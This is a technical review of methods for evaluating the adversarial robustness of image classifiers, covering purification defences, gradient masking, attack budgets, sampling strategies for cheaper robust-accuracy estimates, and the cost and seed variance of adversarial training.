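The studies may differ in details such as the images and the exact version of DiffPure, so small gaps between rows mean little. Still, the two strongest attacks computed their gradients differently and ended up only one point apart. *ADBM* also found that more steps or more runs did not raise the success rate further. This is better evidence than the plateau Nie and colleagues found, because theirs came from varying the settings of a single gradient method.

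Other purification defences lost even more robust accuracy in Lee and Kim's tests. Researchers had evaluated many of them with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), an attack that replaces the hard-to-differentiate part of the defence with a simpler function when computing the gradient. Against BPDA, a diffusion defence called GDMP had 75.59% robust accuracy, and DISCO, which isn't based on diffusion, had 47.18%. When Lee and Kim computed gradients through the defences directly, these figures fell to 24.06% and 0%.

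The choice of attack also changes how purification compares with adversarial training. Under AutoAttack with the better gradients, DiffPure had 63.60% robust accuracy, about the same as the 63.38% of an adversarially trained network. Under PGD, the network had 66.01% and DiffPure 46.84%. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports the same pattern, with adversarial training ahead under PGD and purification ahead under AutoAttack. Since robust accuracy is a worst case, the fair comparison uses each defence's lowest figure, which is 63.38% for the adversarially trained network and 46.84% for DiffPure.

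#### ImageNet

Most of this evidence is from CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 38.71% for DiffPure and 39.11% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. DiffPure had originally led by 3.0 points and now trailed by 0.4, but its score fell by only 2.2 points, about one standard error for 512 images.

One possible reason for the small drop is that Lee and Kim ran only 20 PGD steps on ImageNet, a tenth of the number they used on CIFAR-10. DiffPure's true robust accuracy could be much lower. PGD was also the weaker attack on the adversarially trained network, whose accuracy AutoAttack had reduced to 37.89%. If we compare the lower figure for each defence, DiffPure is 0.8 points ahead. With these attacks and so few images, we can't tell which defence is more robust on ImageNet.

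Stronger attacks still take a lot of compute. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes two attempts to attack a diffusion purifier. A BPDA attack, which needed little compute, left accuracy on 100 images at 69%, higher than without an attack, so its gradients were useless. A second attack computed gradients through the entire defence and succeeded. It started from 64 images and took two A100 graphics cards two days, or about 1.5 card-hours per image. At that rate, RobustBench's 5,000 images would take more than 300 card-days.

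Some recent work on purifiers uses stronger attacks. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, and instead uses PGD with 200 steps, 20 runs per step and exact gradients. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version of DiffPure under DiffBreak, an attack introduced in 2025. DiffBreak makes smooth changes that are small by a perceptual measure, instead of limiting the change to each pixel value. Because the 0.0% measures robustness to a different kind of change, it doesn't replace the estimate of about 46%.

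#### Randomised defences can also look too weak

The rule that an attack can only overstate robustness assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same image. But a randomised defence sometimes misclassifies an unaltered image by chance. Suppose it does so 2% of the time for one image. If the attacker checks the answer after each of 100 steps and stops at the first error, the defence has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of failing at least once, even if the attack has no effect.

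*Keep It Real* shows this effect by plotting both the accuracy at each step and the share of images never misclassified up to that step. Running the finished adversarial example through the defence several more times, with new noise, shows whether it fools the defence reliably or did so only by chance.

Measured robustness also depends on whether the attacker knows the noise. Liu and colleagues tested two purifiers built on the DiffPure method, and both lost most of their robustness when the attacker had the exact random values that the defence would use. The researchers concluded that the purifiers remove perturbations poorly and resist attacks mainly because randomness hides the best attack direction. A defender who can keep the noise secret still benefits from it, so accuracy against an attacker who knows the noise is a different measure from the robust accuracy in the table.

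### Ensemble everything everywhere

The defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, which scored 78.13% on 128 CIFAR-10 images, also did much worse against stronger attacks. It combines predictions from several layers of a network and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that the randomness and the way of combining predictions masked the gradients. Attacks adapted to the defence lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to less than 15%.

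The two studies probably tested different versions of the model, because their starting figures differ. Even so, the gap between their results is much larger than sampling error would explain. A reader who allowed only for the small sample would have expected at least 70%.

### Comparing attacks under equal budgets

Whether one attack is stronger than another depends partly on how much compute each receives. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, limits every attack to a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. Counting passes is fairer than counting steps because some attacks make several passes in one step.

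With 2,000 passes, PGD can take 1,000 steps. The first two attacks in AutoAttack take 100 and 900 steps, so together they would use up about all 2,000 passes before the third attack began. A ranking under this limit shows which attacks do best with 2,000 passes, but an attack that improves slowly could rank low there and still find the most adversarial examples with 10,000. The result with 10,000 passes matters more to someone who wants the lowest possible upper bound on robust accuracy.

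Papers on query attacks often report the average number of queries over successful attacks only. This can make the better attack look worse, as in this made-up example with a limit of 5,000 queries per image.

| Images | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50% | succeeds after 100 queries | succeeds after 80 queries |
| Next 30% | fails | succeeds after 2,000 queries |
| Hardest 20% | fails | fails |
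| **Average over successes** | **100** | **800** |
| **Average with failures counted as 5,000** | **2,550** | **1,640** |

Attack B needs fewer queries than A on every image that A can break, and it also breaks images that A cannot. Its average number of queries per success is still eight times A's, because that average includes the difficult images on which A failed. Stopping B after 100 queries would lower its average to 80 and make it look ten times as efficient, although it would break fewer images.

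Counting each failure as having used the full query limit puts the attacks in the right order, but the averages then depend on the chosen limit. A plot of success rate against number of queries avoids this. It takes no extra compute, since it only requires recording the query at which each image was first misclassified. If two attacks succeed on different images, it also helps to compare their query counts on the images that both broke.

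### What a small subset can refute

Finding an adversarial example shows that the model is not robust on that image, but if an attack fails to find one, a stronger attack might still succeed. A few images can therefore be enough to disprove a claim of robustness, but even a large number can't confirm it.

DiffPure's published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 70.64%. If that figure were correct, an attack on 100 random images would leave 62 or fewer correctly classified only about 4% of the time. If a better attack can reduce accuracy on the full test set to 46.84%, it will leave 62 or fewer correct in more than 99% of such samples (arithmetic). The better attack would therefore almost certainly have contradicted the published figure with only a fifth of the images used in the original evaluation.

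The number of images needed to refute a robustness claim depends on how far the attack lowers accuracy. An attack that leaves 67 of 100 random images correctly classified is no evidence against a claim of 70%, because chance alone often produces such a gap. Researchers need thousands of images to refute a lead of one or two points, just as they do to establish one.

The images must also be a random sample for the result to extend to the full set. If someone picks 100 fragile images from ImageNet and breaks all of them, this proves only that robust accuracy on the 50,000 is at most 99.8%. The perturbations must stay within the stated limit. The attack must also target the defence as its designers intended it, including their preprocessing, because a mistake in reimplementing a defence can make it look weak.

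If an attack fails on all of 5,000 random images, the rule of three limits only that attack's success rate, not the success rate of a stronger one. DISCO kept 47.18% accuracy against BPDA but none against an attack that used direct gradients. Testing BPDA on more images would only have measured the 47.18% more precisely.

Attacks that would fail for different reasons provide better evidence than additional images. DiffPure's accuracy was nearly the same whether the attack used the gradient of a shortened version of the defence or the exact gradient, so an error in either gradient is unlikely to explain the result. But both attacks used PGD and could have missed the same adversarial examples, so this accuracy is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a lower bound would require certification.

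## Ways to estimate full-set robustness with less compute

Of the ways to estimate robust accuracy, running a strong attack on every image takes the most compute. Researchers can use less by running the strong attack on fewer images, chosen so that the estimate stays unbiased, by using an attack that finds nearly as many adversarial examples in fewer steps, or by doing both.

### Running attacks in sequence

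AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. If s is 1 for an attack that the image survives and 0 for one that succeeds, the image's final score is a product:

```
score = s₁ · s₂ · s₃ · s₄
```

An image counts as robust only if it withstands every attack. An evaluation can therefore drop each image after the first successful attack and still get the same robust accuracy as if it had run every attack on every image. The order of the attacks affects only the amount of compute, so it makes sense to start with the attacks that need the least. Because this procedure doesn't test whether later attacks would also have broken the dropped images, a study that ranks attacks has to run each of them on all images.

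*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) reports how many forward and backward passes AutoAttack used on ten robust ImageNet models. The average was 2,794 passes per image for a model with 27.7% robust accuracy and 5,347 for one with 53.9%. An image that survives every attack needs about 9,700 passes, so running the attacks in sequence saves about 71% of the work on the first model but only 45% on the second (calculated from these figures). About 98% of the passes run on the second model go to images that AutoAttack never breaks.

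*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saves more compute by omitting FAB, which its authors found much less effective than the other attacks, and tests on a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR test images. Omitting FAB saves about 28% of the passes on an image that survives every attack (calculated here), and the result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy for the images tested. The reported accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. Testing 2,500 of 10,000 images gives a standard error of 0.8 to 0.9 points at most levels of robustness, so the choice of images could explain the whole difference.

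### Attacking a random sample of the survivors

Since the survivors take up nearly all the compute, the next saving is to run the strong attack on only some of them. The procedure has two stages:

1. Run a cheap attack on n random images. Let p̂ be the share that survive, counting images that the model misclassifies from the start as failures.
2. Run the strong attack on a random m of the survivors. Let q̂ be the share of these that survive again.

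The estimate of robust accuracy is p̂ · q̂. To find its variance, write the two measured shares as p + e and q + d, where e and d are their sampling errors. The error of the product is then

```
(p + e)(q + d) − pq  =  q·e + p·d + e·d
```

The last term is tiny and can be ignored. Because the second stage draws its images at random, its error is unrelated to the first, and the variances add up:

```
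variance  ≈  q² · p(1 − p) / n  +  p² · q(1 − q) / m
```

The results for Swin-L give realistic numbers. PGD left about 59.5% of images correctly classified and AutoAttack 57.3%, so AutoAttack should break about 3.7% of the images that survive PGD. Suppose a study runs PGD on 5,000 images and AutoAttack on 500 of the roughly 2,975 survivors:

```
estimate  =  0.595 × 0.963  =  57.3%

variance  =  0.963² × 0.595 × 0.405 / 5,000  +  0.595² × 0.963 × 0.037 / 500
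          =  0.0000447 + 0.0000252

standard error  =  0.84 points
```

At 100 steps per image for PGD and 4,900 for AutoAttack, this takes 2.95 million steps. Running AutoAttack on all 5,000 images would take 24.5 million steps and reduce the standard error only to 0.70 points. With AutoAttack alone, 2.95 million steps would be enough to test about 600 images, with a standard error of 2.0 points.

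The saving is smaller in practice because AutoAttack already stops attacking images once it breaks them. The two-stage plan takes about 5.7 million forward and backward passes, and AutoAttack on all 5,000 images takes about 28 million, so the saving is a factor of five instead of eight (arithmetic).

The method works well because the second stage only has to estimate a small correction. If PGD misses more, the correction is larger and less certain. For MixedNUTS, where AutoAttack should break about 14% of the images that survive PGD, the same plan has a standard error of 1.2 points. The second stage also needs enough images to find some failures. If it uses only 50 images that survive PGD on Swin-L, AutoAttack has a 15% chance of breaking none of them, and the estimate would then be no lower than PGD's.

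The survivors tested in the second stage must be chosen at random. If researchers pick those that look easiest to break, q̂ will be too low. Any bias in the strong attack also carries over to the estimate, so the method would not have corrected DiffPure's original result, where AutoAttack itself was too weak.

To compare two models this way, a study can give every image a random number and run the strong attack on each model's lowest-numbered survivors. The two models will have many of these images in common, which preserves some of the benefit of a paired comparison.

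An attack that needs little compute is sometimes enough to compare two defences. Scionis and colleagues describe a laboratory that has fully evaluated one defence and wants to know whether a new one is better. More attacks can only lower the new defence's score, so the laboratory can reject it if the low-compute attack already puts it clearly below the old one. In their CIFAR-10 example, the new model kept 36.0% accuracy after the attacks that needed the least compute, while the old one kept 66.7% after the full set of attacks. Rejecting the new model at that point avoided two thirds of the evaluation. The decision assumes that the old defence's score is accurate. If a better attack would break that defence, the laboratory may have rejected the more robust model.

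### Stratified sampling by margin

Stratified sampling divides the full set into groups and samples each one separately. A useful way to group the images is by the model's margin on the unaltered image, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any wrong class. Calculating it for all 50,000 images takes 50,000 forward passes, about as many as AutoAttack needs for five images that withstand it.

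If group h makes up a share W of the full set, and the attack leaves a share p̂ of its n sampled images correctly classified, then

```
estimate  =  Σ  W(h) · p̂(h)

variance  =  Σ  W(h)² · p(h)(1 − p(h)) / n(h)
```

The simplest version has two groups, the images that the model classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. The second group needs no attack, because its robust accuracy is zero. Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 78% and a robust accuracy of 57%. A random sample of 5,000 images includes about 3,900 that the model classifies correctly, and it estimates robust accuracy with a standard error of 0.70 points. If the study instead attacks 3,900 correctly classified images and multiplies the result by the clean accuracy of the full set, the standard error falls to 0.55 points. Both methods attack about the same number of images, but random sampling would need a sample of about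 8,000 to match this precision.

Dividing the correctly classified images by margin can reduce the error further, as in this made-up example:

| Group | Share of full set | Robust | Attacked, equal numbers | Attacked, best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 22% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Small margin | 26% | 35% | 1,300 | 1,993 |
| Medium margin | 26% | 85% | 1,300 | 1,492 |
| Large margin | 26% | 99% | 1,300 | 415 |

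Sampling equal numbers of images from each group gives a standard error of 0.44 points. The best allocation makes each group's sample proportional to W · √(p(1 − p)), which reduces the error to 0.39 points by sampling more images where the outcome is uncertain. It also saves compute because it samples fewer images with a large margin, which usually survive and so take the most passes.

The weights W are essential when the groups are sampled at different rates. In the best allocation above, a simple average over the 3,900 attacked images gives 61%. Multiplying that by the clean accuracy would give a robust accuracy of 47.5%, almost ten points too low. Weighting each group by its share of the full set gives the correct 57%.

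Stratification helps only if the margin predicts which images the attack will break. The study of source images by Ozbulak and colleagues found this relationship for transfer attacks on undefended models. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found a related pattern in white-box attacks on five defences (*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*). They identified the images that an attack could break within 2,000 iterations, then ran the attack again and tracked each image's margin. The breakable images were usually closer to misclassification than the others long before the attack succeeded.

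It may help to group the images that survive a low-compute attack by their remaining margin, and to run the strong attack on more of those near the decision boundary. If the margin poorly predicts whether the strong attack succeeds, sampling each group in proportion to its size is still about as precise as random sampling. Sampling the groups at different rates can be less precise than random sampling, because it may take too few images from a group that is less robust than expected.

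### Active testing and small informative subsets

Active testing extends this idea to individual images. A second model predicts which results would be most informative, and the evaluation picks those images more often. In its simplest form, if πᵢ is the probability of picking image i in each draw, the estimate is

```
estimate  =  (1/n) · Σ  sᵢ / (N · πᵢ)
```

An image sampled at a tenth of the average rate gets a weight of ten. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased, but if the predictions are bad, a few heavily weighted images can make it very imprecise.

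*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) developed this approach and tested it on ordinary prediction error. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) instead used the results of earlier language models to choose about 100 questions for estimating a new model's score on a benchmark of thousands. Neither paper covered adversarial robustness.

Choosing an informative subset for robustness would require image-by-image results from many earlier models under the same attack. The subset should work best for new models that resemble those earlier ones. Most leading ImageNet entries are adversarially trained networks, so a subset based on their results could give a misleading estimate for a purifier, which may fail on different images. Active testing is safer because its weights keep the estimate unbiased even when the predictions are wrong.

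### The Probability Margin Attack

All these methods would benefit from a cheap attack that misses less. Xie and colleagues developed the Probability Margin Attack (PMA) for this purpose. It maximises the difference between the probability of the strongest wrong class and that of the correct class:

```
L  =  p(strongest wrong class) − p(correct class)
```

Maximizing cross-entropy lowers the correct class's probability without targeting a particular wrong class. The gradient of the new loss combines that direction with one towards the most probable wrong class, and weights each direction by the current probability of its class.

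PMA takes 100 steps in two stages. For the first 25, it either raises the probability of the wrong class or lowers that of the correct one, alternating from one restart to the next. For the other 75, it uses the difference between the two probabilities. In each stage, the step size starts at twice the perturbation limit and shrinks towards zero. One long run is a stronger attack than several short ones. Splitting the 100 steps over five restarts raised the measured robust accuracy of Swin-B from 54.41% to 54.68%.

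On the 11 ImageNet models, PMA's estimates of robust accuracy were 0.08 to 0.34 percentage points above AutoAttack's, a much smaller gap than PGD's. Both PMA's loss and its two stages help narrow the gap. For Swin-L, changing the loss lowered PGD's estimate from 59.47% to 57.97%, and adding the two stages lowered it to 57.35%. AutoAttack's estimate was 57.26%.

On one RTX 3090 graphics card, PMA took 718 seconds for Swin-B, slightly less than PGD and about 3% of AutoAttack's 22,328 seconds.

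The next table compares the total error, in percentage points, of four plans under the earlier budget of 500,000 attack steps. The calculations again treat AutoAttack's result as the truth and assume 4,900 steps per image.

| Plan | Swin-L | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on 5,000 images | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| AutoAttack on 102 images | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| PGD on 1,500 images, then AutoAttack on 71 survivors | 1.8 | 2.9 |
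| PMA on 5,000 images | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The two-stage plan beats both single attacks, and PMA does better than the plan. But we know PMA's bias is small only because Xie and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on these models. For a new defence, a study could run PMA first, then run AutoAttack on 500 randomly chosen images that survive PMA. If AutoAttack breaks none of them, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that it would break at most about 0.6% of all the surviving images. That would lower a robust accuracy of 57% by at most about 0.3 points.

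That check matters because PMA still has one of the problems that Croce and Hein found in PGD. If the model gives the correct class a probability of almost 1, the gradient of the probability margin also shrinks to almost zero (this follows from the formula). A very confident model could therefore look more robust than it is.

PMA+ adds the targeted version of APGD, with nine target classes, for a total of 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy was lower under PMA+ than under AutoAttack on all 29 models tested, by 0.03 to 0.09 points on ImageNet, and PMA+ took about a quarter of the time. The differences in accuracy are too small to matter in most comparisons, so the main advantage is speed. However, PMA+ leaves out Square Attack, which is AutoAttack's only protection against misleading gradients. This makes PMA+ a reasonable substitute for AutoAttack on adversarially trained networks, but less so on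 an unfamiliar kind of defence.

### Adaptive Auto Attack

Adaptive Auto Attack, the method that Liu, Cheng and colleagues introduced, saves steps by learning from its own earlier runs. It has two parts:

- **Starting points.** In the first run, the attack moves each image so as to change the class scores in a random direction, and then starts PGD from there. It records which directions led to adversarial examples and favours similar ones in later restarts. The useful directions turned out to differ from one defence to another.
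- **Discarding.** Before each restart, it ranks the remaining images by loss and stops attacking those that are furthest from misclassification. The share it discards rises from zero in the first run to as much as 97%, and the images that remain get more steps.

The discarded images still count as robust, whereas removing the hardest images from a test set would leave them out of the score. The result is therefore a valid upper bound on robust accuracy for the images tested, but it will be too high if more attack steps would have made the model misclassify some of the discarded images.

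Liu and colleagues report a tenfold speed-up, but this figure comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the savings on robust models were smaller:

| Model | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, Adaptive Auto Attack | Fewer forward passes | Fewer backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | 38.14% | 38.12% | 5.7 times | 2.9 times |
| ResNet-50 | 34.66% | 34.64% | 5.6 times | 2.9 times |
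| ResNet-18 | 25.30% | 25.16% | 5.2 times | 2.7 times |

For models with a robust accuracy near 35%, AutoAttack makes about 2,800 forward passes per image on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Adaptive Auto Attack makes about 240 on CIFAR-100 and 490 on ImageNet (calculated from the published totals), so it saves less on ImageNet.

Adaptive Auto Attack needs its later restarts to be effective. When Xie and colleagues limited it to 100 steps on seven CIFAR-10 models, it left robust accuracy at least 0.5 points higher than PMA did on every model. At its normal settings it matched or slightly beat AutoAttack, so it suits a study that has enough compute for more than 100 steps but not for the full AutoAttack.

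### Attack combinations chosen by algorithm

An algorithm can also divide the compute between attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used one to combine AutoAttack's components, aiming for a high success rate in few steps.

Scionis and colleagues extended this approach in July 2026. Their algorithm starts with an empty combination and repeatedly adds an attack or extends a run, choosing whichever brings the largest improvement per additional pass. They used 17 models to choose the combinations and 13 others to test them. The three versions use up to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. Each larger version extends the previous one, so a laboratory can start with the smallest and continue later.

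For robust accuracy at a single limit, these combinations save little compute on ImageNet. On the five held-out ImageNet models, the version with the fewest passes estimated robust accuracy 0.2 to 1.5 points higher than AutoAttack did at 4/255. For the two least robust of these models, AutoAttack also used fewer passes per image (3,244 and 3,904). Even with 12,000 passes, the combinations' estimates remained 0.1 to 0.9 points above AutoAttack's on all five models.

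Their advantage is that one run gives robust accuracy at every perturbation limit, because they look for the smallest change that fools the model. AutoAttack needs a separate run for each limit. The choice of limit can affect conclusions, since all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking as the limit changed. Some of those moves may be due to chance, because the study used 1,000 images and two of the models differ by only one image at 4/255.

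The combinations also contain no gradient-free attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the combinations may overestimate the robustness of defences that hide their gradients. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) object to fixed attacks in general. They broke thirteen published defences, but no single strategy would have worked on all of them. They concluded that such attacks can't be automated, because each must be carefully tuned to the defence. A faster fixed attack reduces the compute needed to evaluate familiar kinds of defence, but a new kind still needs an attack designed for it.

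### Scores that avoid attacks

Some researchers have tried to measure robustness without searching for adversarial examples. The best-known score is CLEVER, which estimates how far an image can move before its class could change. It divides the correct class's lead by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink nearby. For an ℓ∞ limit and one wrong class j,

```
score  =  (z_y − z_j)  /  max ‖∇ₓ(z_y − z_j)‖₁
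```

where z_y and z_j are the two class scores on the unaltered image and the maximum is over all points in a region around it. If the exact maximum were known, no smaller change within that region could turn the image into class j. The smallest score over all wrong classes would then be a guaranteed lower bound on the change needed, which an attack cannot provide.

However, CLEVER has to estimate the maximum. It calculates gradients at random points and extrapolates from the largest ones using extreme value theory, the statistics of very large observations. With 100 batches of 100 points, for example, this takes 10,000 gradients for one image and one wrong class, about twice the 4,900 steps that Xie and colleagues count for AutoAttack on a whole image. *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes CLEVER's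 lower bound as often incorrect and slow to compute.

Goodfellow (2018) had already raised a more serious objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. If a model's output is flat almost everywhere and changes abruptly in a few places, most random points will have gradients near zero. CLEVER then divides by a number that is much too small and gives a very high robustness score. Gradient-based attacks fail on such models for the same reason, so CLEVER can't serve as an independent check on those attacks. Its score estimates a lower bound and may be higher than the true value.

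Wang and colleagues proposed the Adversarial Converging Time Score as a faster alternative. It also divides the lead of the correct class by the speed at which that lead shrinks, but it measures the speed along the directions an attack takes. The score therefore depends on how good the attack is. If the lead grows instead of shrinking, the method gives the image the highest score, as if no attack could succeed. The attack may have moved in the wrong direction, so this is another form of weak-attack bias.

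Scores like these could still be useful for dividing images into groups before an attack, if they take little enough compute to calculate. A misleading score would make a properly weighted estimate less precise but would not bias it, because the attack results would still determine which images count as robust.

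## Evaluations that require retraining models

The evaluations described so far attack a finished model. For example, the 59.56% that RobustBench lists for Swin-L is the robust accuracy of one set of weights. A paper that proposes a training method makes a broader claim, that networks trained this way tend to be more robust than networks trained another way. Retraining the same network with a new random seed changes the starting weights, the order of the images and the random cropping, and so changes the robust accuracy too. A study with one training run per method therefore has a sample of one for each method, even if it attacks all 50,000 validation images.

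Most ImageNet papers report one training run per method. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) repeated one CIFAR-10 setting five times but reported a single result per setting on ImageNet. They evidently attacked the full ImageNet validation set, since their accuracies are all multiples of 0.002%, or one image in 50,000. The sampling error over images was about 0.2 percentage points, but the error from training each network only once is unknown.

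Some defences depend on two training runs. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*, train a network so that its gradients are nearly at right angles to those of a reference network, which makes attacks transfer less well between them. A different reference network might give a different result, so a test of the method would have to vary both networks.

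### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise the loss on the worst permitted alteration of each training image:

```
min over θ  of   Σᵢ  max { L( f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ )  :  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }
```

For every batch of images, adversarial training runs a K-step attack on the current network, then updates the weights using the altered images. The update takes about as much computation as one attack step, so adversarial training takes about K + 1 times as much as ordinary training.

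According to *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), each network in a public family of ImageNet models was trained for 90 epochs, or passes over the training set, with three attack steps per update. With about 1.28 million training images, training one network takes about 920 million forward and backward passes (1.28 million × 90 × 4 × 2). AutoAttack needs about 280 million to test a model with 57% robust accuracy on the full validation set, and a tenth of that on 5,000 images. A laboratory with enough compute to train such a model once can therefore usually attack every validation image, but it may not have enough to train the model again.

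Researchers first trained ImageNet models on adversarial examples from single-step attacks, which only doubles the training computation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that this made networks robust to single-step attacks, but Shafahi and colleagues note that an iterative attack broke the 2016 model completely. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) then applied multi-step PGD training to ImageNet, using 53 machines in parallel. The table shows how much computation later models took in GPU-hours, the number of graphics cards times the hours of training. The comparison is rough because the cards differ in speed.

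| Year | Attack during training | Network | Graphics cards | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 30 steps | ResNet-101 | 128 V100 | 38 | 4,900 |
| 2018 | 30 steps | ResNet-152 | 128 V100 | 52 | 6,700 |
| 2019 | 30 steps, limit set per image | ResNet-50 | 64 V100 | 92 | 5,900 |
| 2019 | 30 steps, limit set per image | ResNet-152 | 128 V100 | 94 | 12,000 |
| 2019 | 2 steps | ResNet-50 | 4 P100 | 174 | 700 |
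| 2019 | "free" | ResNet-50 | 4 P100 | 50 | 200 |
| 2020 | "fast", 1 step | ResNet-50 | 4 RTX 2080 Ti | 12 | 49 |

The 2018 figures come from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), and the figures with a separate limit for each image come from *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019). Shafahi and colleagues measured both the two-step and the "free" training.

"Free" training avoids a separate attack by computing the gradients for the weights and the pixels in the same backward pass, which adds little computation, and updating both at once. It repeats each batch m times in a row so that the perturbation can build up, and divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation the same. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) introduced "fast" training, which returns to a single attack step but starts it from a random point within the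 perturbation limit. Wong and colleagues also cut training to 15 epochs and used smaller images at first, so an epoch took 20 minutes in the early phase and 96 minutes in the last.

Part of the time saved by "fast" training came from its use of mixed-precision arithmetic. On the same machine, "free" training took 52 hours at normal precision and 39 at mixed precision. "Fast" training was 4.3 times as fast as "free" training at normal precision, but 3.2 times as fast when both used mixed precision.

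"Free" and "fast" training both produced somewhat less robust models. With perturbations limited to 4/255, Shafahi and colleagues' two-step PGD model had 36.3% robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, and their "free" model had 31.8%. In Wong and colleagues' tests, robust accuracy was 31.1% with "free" training and 30.2% with "fast" training.

When training is this short, testing can take more compute than training. Fifteen epochs with one attack step take about 77 million forward and backward passes, some of them on small images. AutoAttack would need about 140 million passes to test a model with 28% robust accuracy on the full validation set (our calculation).

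The most robust recent models train for much longer. Singh and colleagues started from pretrained weights and trained for up to 300 epochs with a two-step attack. At 300 epochs, each training image goes through the network about 900 times in each direction, compared with 30 for "fast" training, and the networks are often larger too. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* also reports 300 epochs for its ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. *Generalist++* (2025) still cut its ImageNet attacks from ten steps to three to save compute, which reduces the work per update by a factor of 2.75, from 11 forward and backward passes to 4.

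### How errors from runs and images combine

Suppose a study trains m networks with the same method and tests them all on the same n images. The score of run i on image j can be split into an overall average, an effect of the run, an effect of the image and a remainder. Averaging over runs and images gives

```
score(i, j)  =  μ + a(i) + b(j) + e(i, j)

variance of the mean  =  σ_a² / m  +  σ_b² / n  +  σ_e² / (m·n)

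                      =  s² / m  +  v / n

where   s² = σ_a² + σ_e² / n     and     v = σ_b²
```

Here s is the standard deviation of robust accuracy between runs on these n images, which is what papers report. The variance v is taken across images, over the share of runs that withstand the attack on each image. If no image's outcome changed between runs, v would be p(1 − p). Such changes make it somewhat smaller.

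The image term v/n does not shrink as the number of training runs m grows, because every run is tested on the same images. Repeating the evaluation of one model does not shrink it either. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports means and standard errors over 30 evaluations of a vision-language model, because its test set has only 200 images. The repetitions average out randomness in the model's answers, but they do not measure variation between training runs. With 200 images, the standard error is also still up to 3.5 percentage points when the result is generalized to similar images.

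The formula for s² also shows that some of the variation between runs comes from the particular test images used. Each run gets a slightly different set of borderline images right, so scores would differ even if all the runs were equally good on an unlimited supply of images. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026), Jordan found this for ordinary accuracy in 2023, when seeds that did better on one test set did no better on average on another.

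### How much robust accuracy varies between runs

Repeated adversarial training on full ImageNet is rare. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 several times from scratch with a single-step attack. Under PGD at the larger of two perturbation limits, the ResNet-50 runs had an average defence success rate of 60.75%, with a spread of 0.33 points. At the smaller limit, the average was 81.25%, with a spread of 0.09 points. That is higher than the model's clean accuracy of 71.52%, so the rate presumably counts only images classified correctly before the attack. On that assumption, robust accuracy at the larger limit is about 43.4%, with a spread of 0.24 points. Peng and colleagues report a similar spread, 0.27 points, for three runs of an improved ResNet-50.

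Measurements on small images are easier to find. Besides Shafahi and colleagues' five runs, they come from three papers. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) introduced a method called ADR, and *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) introduced one called SNAP. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) used a training set with many images of some classes and few of others.

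| Dataset and training method | Runs | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, "free" | 5 | 46.5% | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 5 | 52.6% | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ADR | 5 | 54.9% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD with SNAP | 4 | 43.1% | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, "free" with SNAP | 4 | 39.2% | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 5 | 22.3% | 0.15 |

*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs, for attacks that change only a few pixels. A range of 0.1 to 0.7 points covers all these results, but each standard deviation is itself uncertain. For example, a standard deviation of 0.18 points measured over five runs has a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.52, assuming the results are normally distributed.

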